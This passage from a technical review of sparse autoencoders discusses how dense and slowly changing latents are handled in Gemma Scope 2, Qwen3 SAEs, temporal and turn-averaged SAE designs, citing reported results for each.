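Google DeepMind has since adopted a frequency penalty for its public SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The main sparsity penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target number. It doesn't depend on which latents are active, so it doesn't single out dense ones. A second penalty targets latents that activate frequently. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, published by Google DeepMind in December 2025, reports that all the models in the suite were trained with this second penalty and that it prevented high-frequency features from forming.

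McDougall and colleagues measured densities on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and report that an aggressive version of the penalty can eliminate all latents with a density above 0.1. Among the remaining latents in the 1B model, those that fired more often were still slightly less interpretable.

A search for dense latents in this suite will therefore find few or none, but that result would not show whether Gemma 3 has dense signals. Researchers also cannot compare the two suites to learn how dense signals change between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, because the training method changed along with the model. This makes context dependence harder to study, because Lampinen and colleagues found directions that reverse during a conversation in Gemma 3 27B, while the candidates for context-dependent latents come from Gemma 2 2B.

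The suite can still be useful to someone who looks for dense signals in other ways. An antipodality score doesn't depend on density, so it could reveal pairs whose thresholds have risen. One could find fragments by grouping latents with similar decoder vectors and measuring how often at least one latent in the group is active. Unlike the original Gemma Scope, the suite also includes extra random seeds for one combination of width and L0 at selected layers.

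Its transcoders need more care because some have an affine skip connection, a linear map from the feed-forward layer's input straight to the predicted output. Google DeepMind recommends these versions for tracing circuits, but the map can carry a dense signal without using any latents, so someone who looks only at the latents could miss that signal completely.

An SAE trained with a plain L0 penalty is a better choice for studying dense latents directly. Lieberum and colleagues used that penalty for the original Gemma Scope. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained in the same way for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Researchers might be able to use these SAEs to repeat the Gemma 2 experiments in another model family, provided that measuring the latents' densities shows that some are dense.

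### Giving slow or dense signals their own place

Other designs avoid the choice between keeping and suppressing dense latents by representing some signals separately, such as with the linear component that Deng and colleagues add alongside an SAE. Signed latents help less, because a frequency penalty would discourage merging two latents into one. Merging two latents of density $p$ into one of density $2p$ raises the squared part of the penalty from $2p^2$ to $4p^2$.

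Several recent designs separate signals by how quickly they change. One is Temporal Feature Analysis, mentioned earlier, in which Lubana and colleagues give the predictable part of an activation and the remainder separate codes:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ by combining information from earlier tokens, and a standard SAE encodes what remains as the novel code $z_{n,t}$. Only the novel code has to be sparse, so a signal that persists through a passage can appear in the predictable code on every token.

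They trained this model on layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, and it reconstructed web text as accurately as the best ordinary SAE they tried. They then split the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves and measured how similar each code was to each half, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Code | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

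Sun and colleagues found their candidates for context-dependent latents in a range of layers that includes layer 15, so the predictable code is a promising place to look for the same signals. But on web text the predictable code makes up about 80% of the reconstruction's length and explains only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel code. Much of it may be close to constant, so researchers should subtract the mean before looking for topics in it.

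In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) list dense activation among the problems of SAEs that ignore token order. They reserve 20% of the latents for high-level features and train these latents to activate similarly on adjacent tokens and differently across texts. On Gemma 2 2B, simple classifiers identified the subject of a question more accurately from these SAEs than from ordinary ones, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. But the training objective discourages latents that activate in much the same way in every text, because they make different texts look alike. The design therefore suits slowly changing features with fixed content, such as "plant biology", better than a direction that marks the main topic of any text.

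Slow signals and dense signals overlap only partly. A latent that fires on meaningful words is dense but switches on and off from one word to the next, so it would probably stay in the novel code.

Turn-averaged SAEs go further by removing quick changes altogether. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the residual stream of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, then train an SAE on the averages in the usual way. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had features for incorrect answers to number puzzles.

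Anthropic reports in a preliminary note from June 2026 that a language model preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When the model had to pick out a turn from ten using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary features, which often include specific words.

Averaging over a turn would hide many of the dense latents described so far. A word-class signal has a similar average in most turns. If an antipodal pair marks one topic in the first half of a turn and another in the second, its signed values may cancel. A turn-averaged SAE could describe the overall subject of a text but miss the switch between topics.

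Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, in which half of the latents must reconstruct the turn average and the whole set must reconstruct each token. Its error on single tokens was 0.167 of their squared length, close to the ordinary SAE's 0.162. Unlike the purely turn-averaged version, it keeps the differences between tokens, so researchers could check whether dense latents end up in the half trained on averages.
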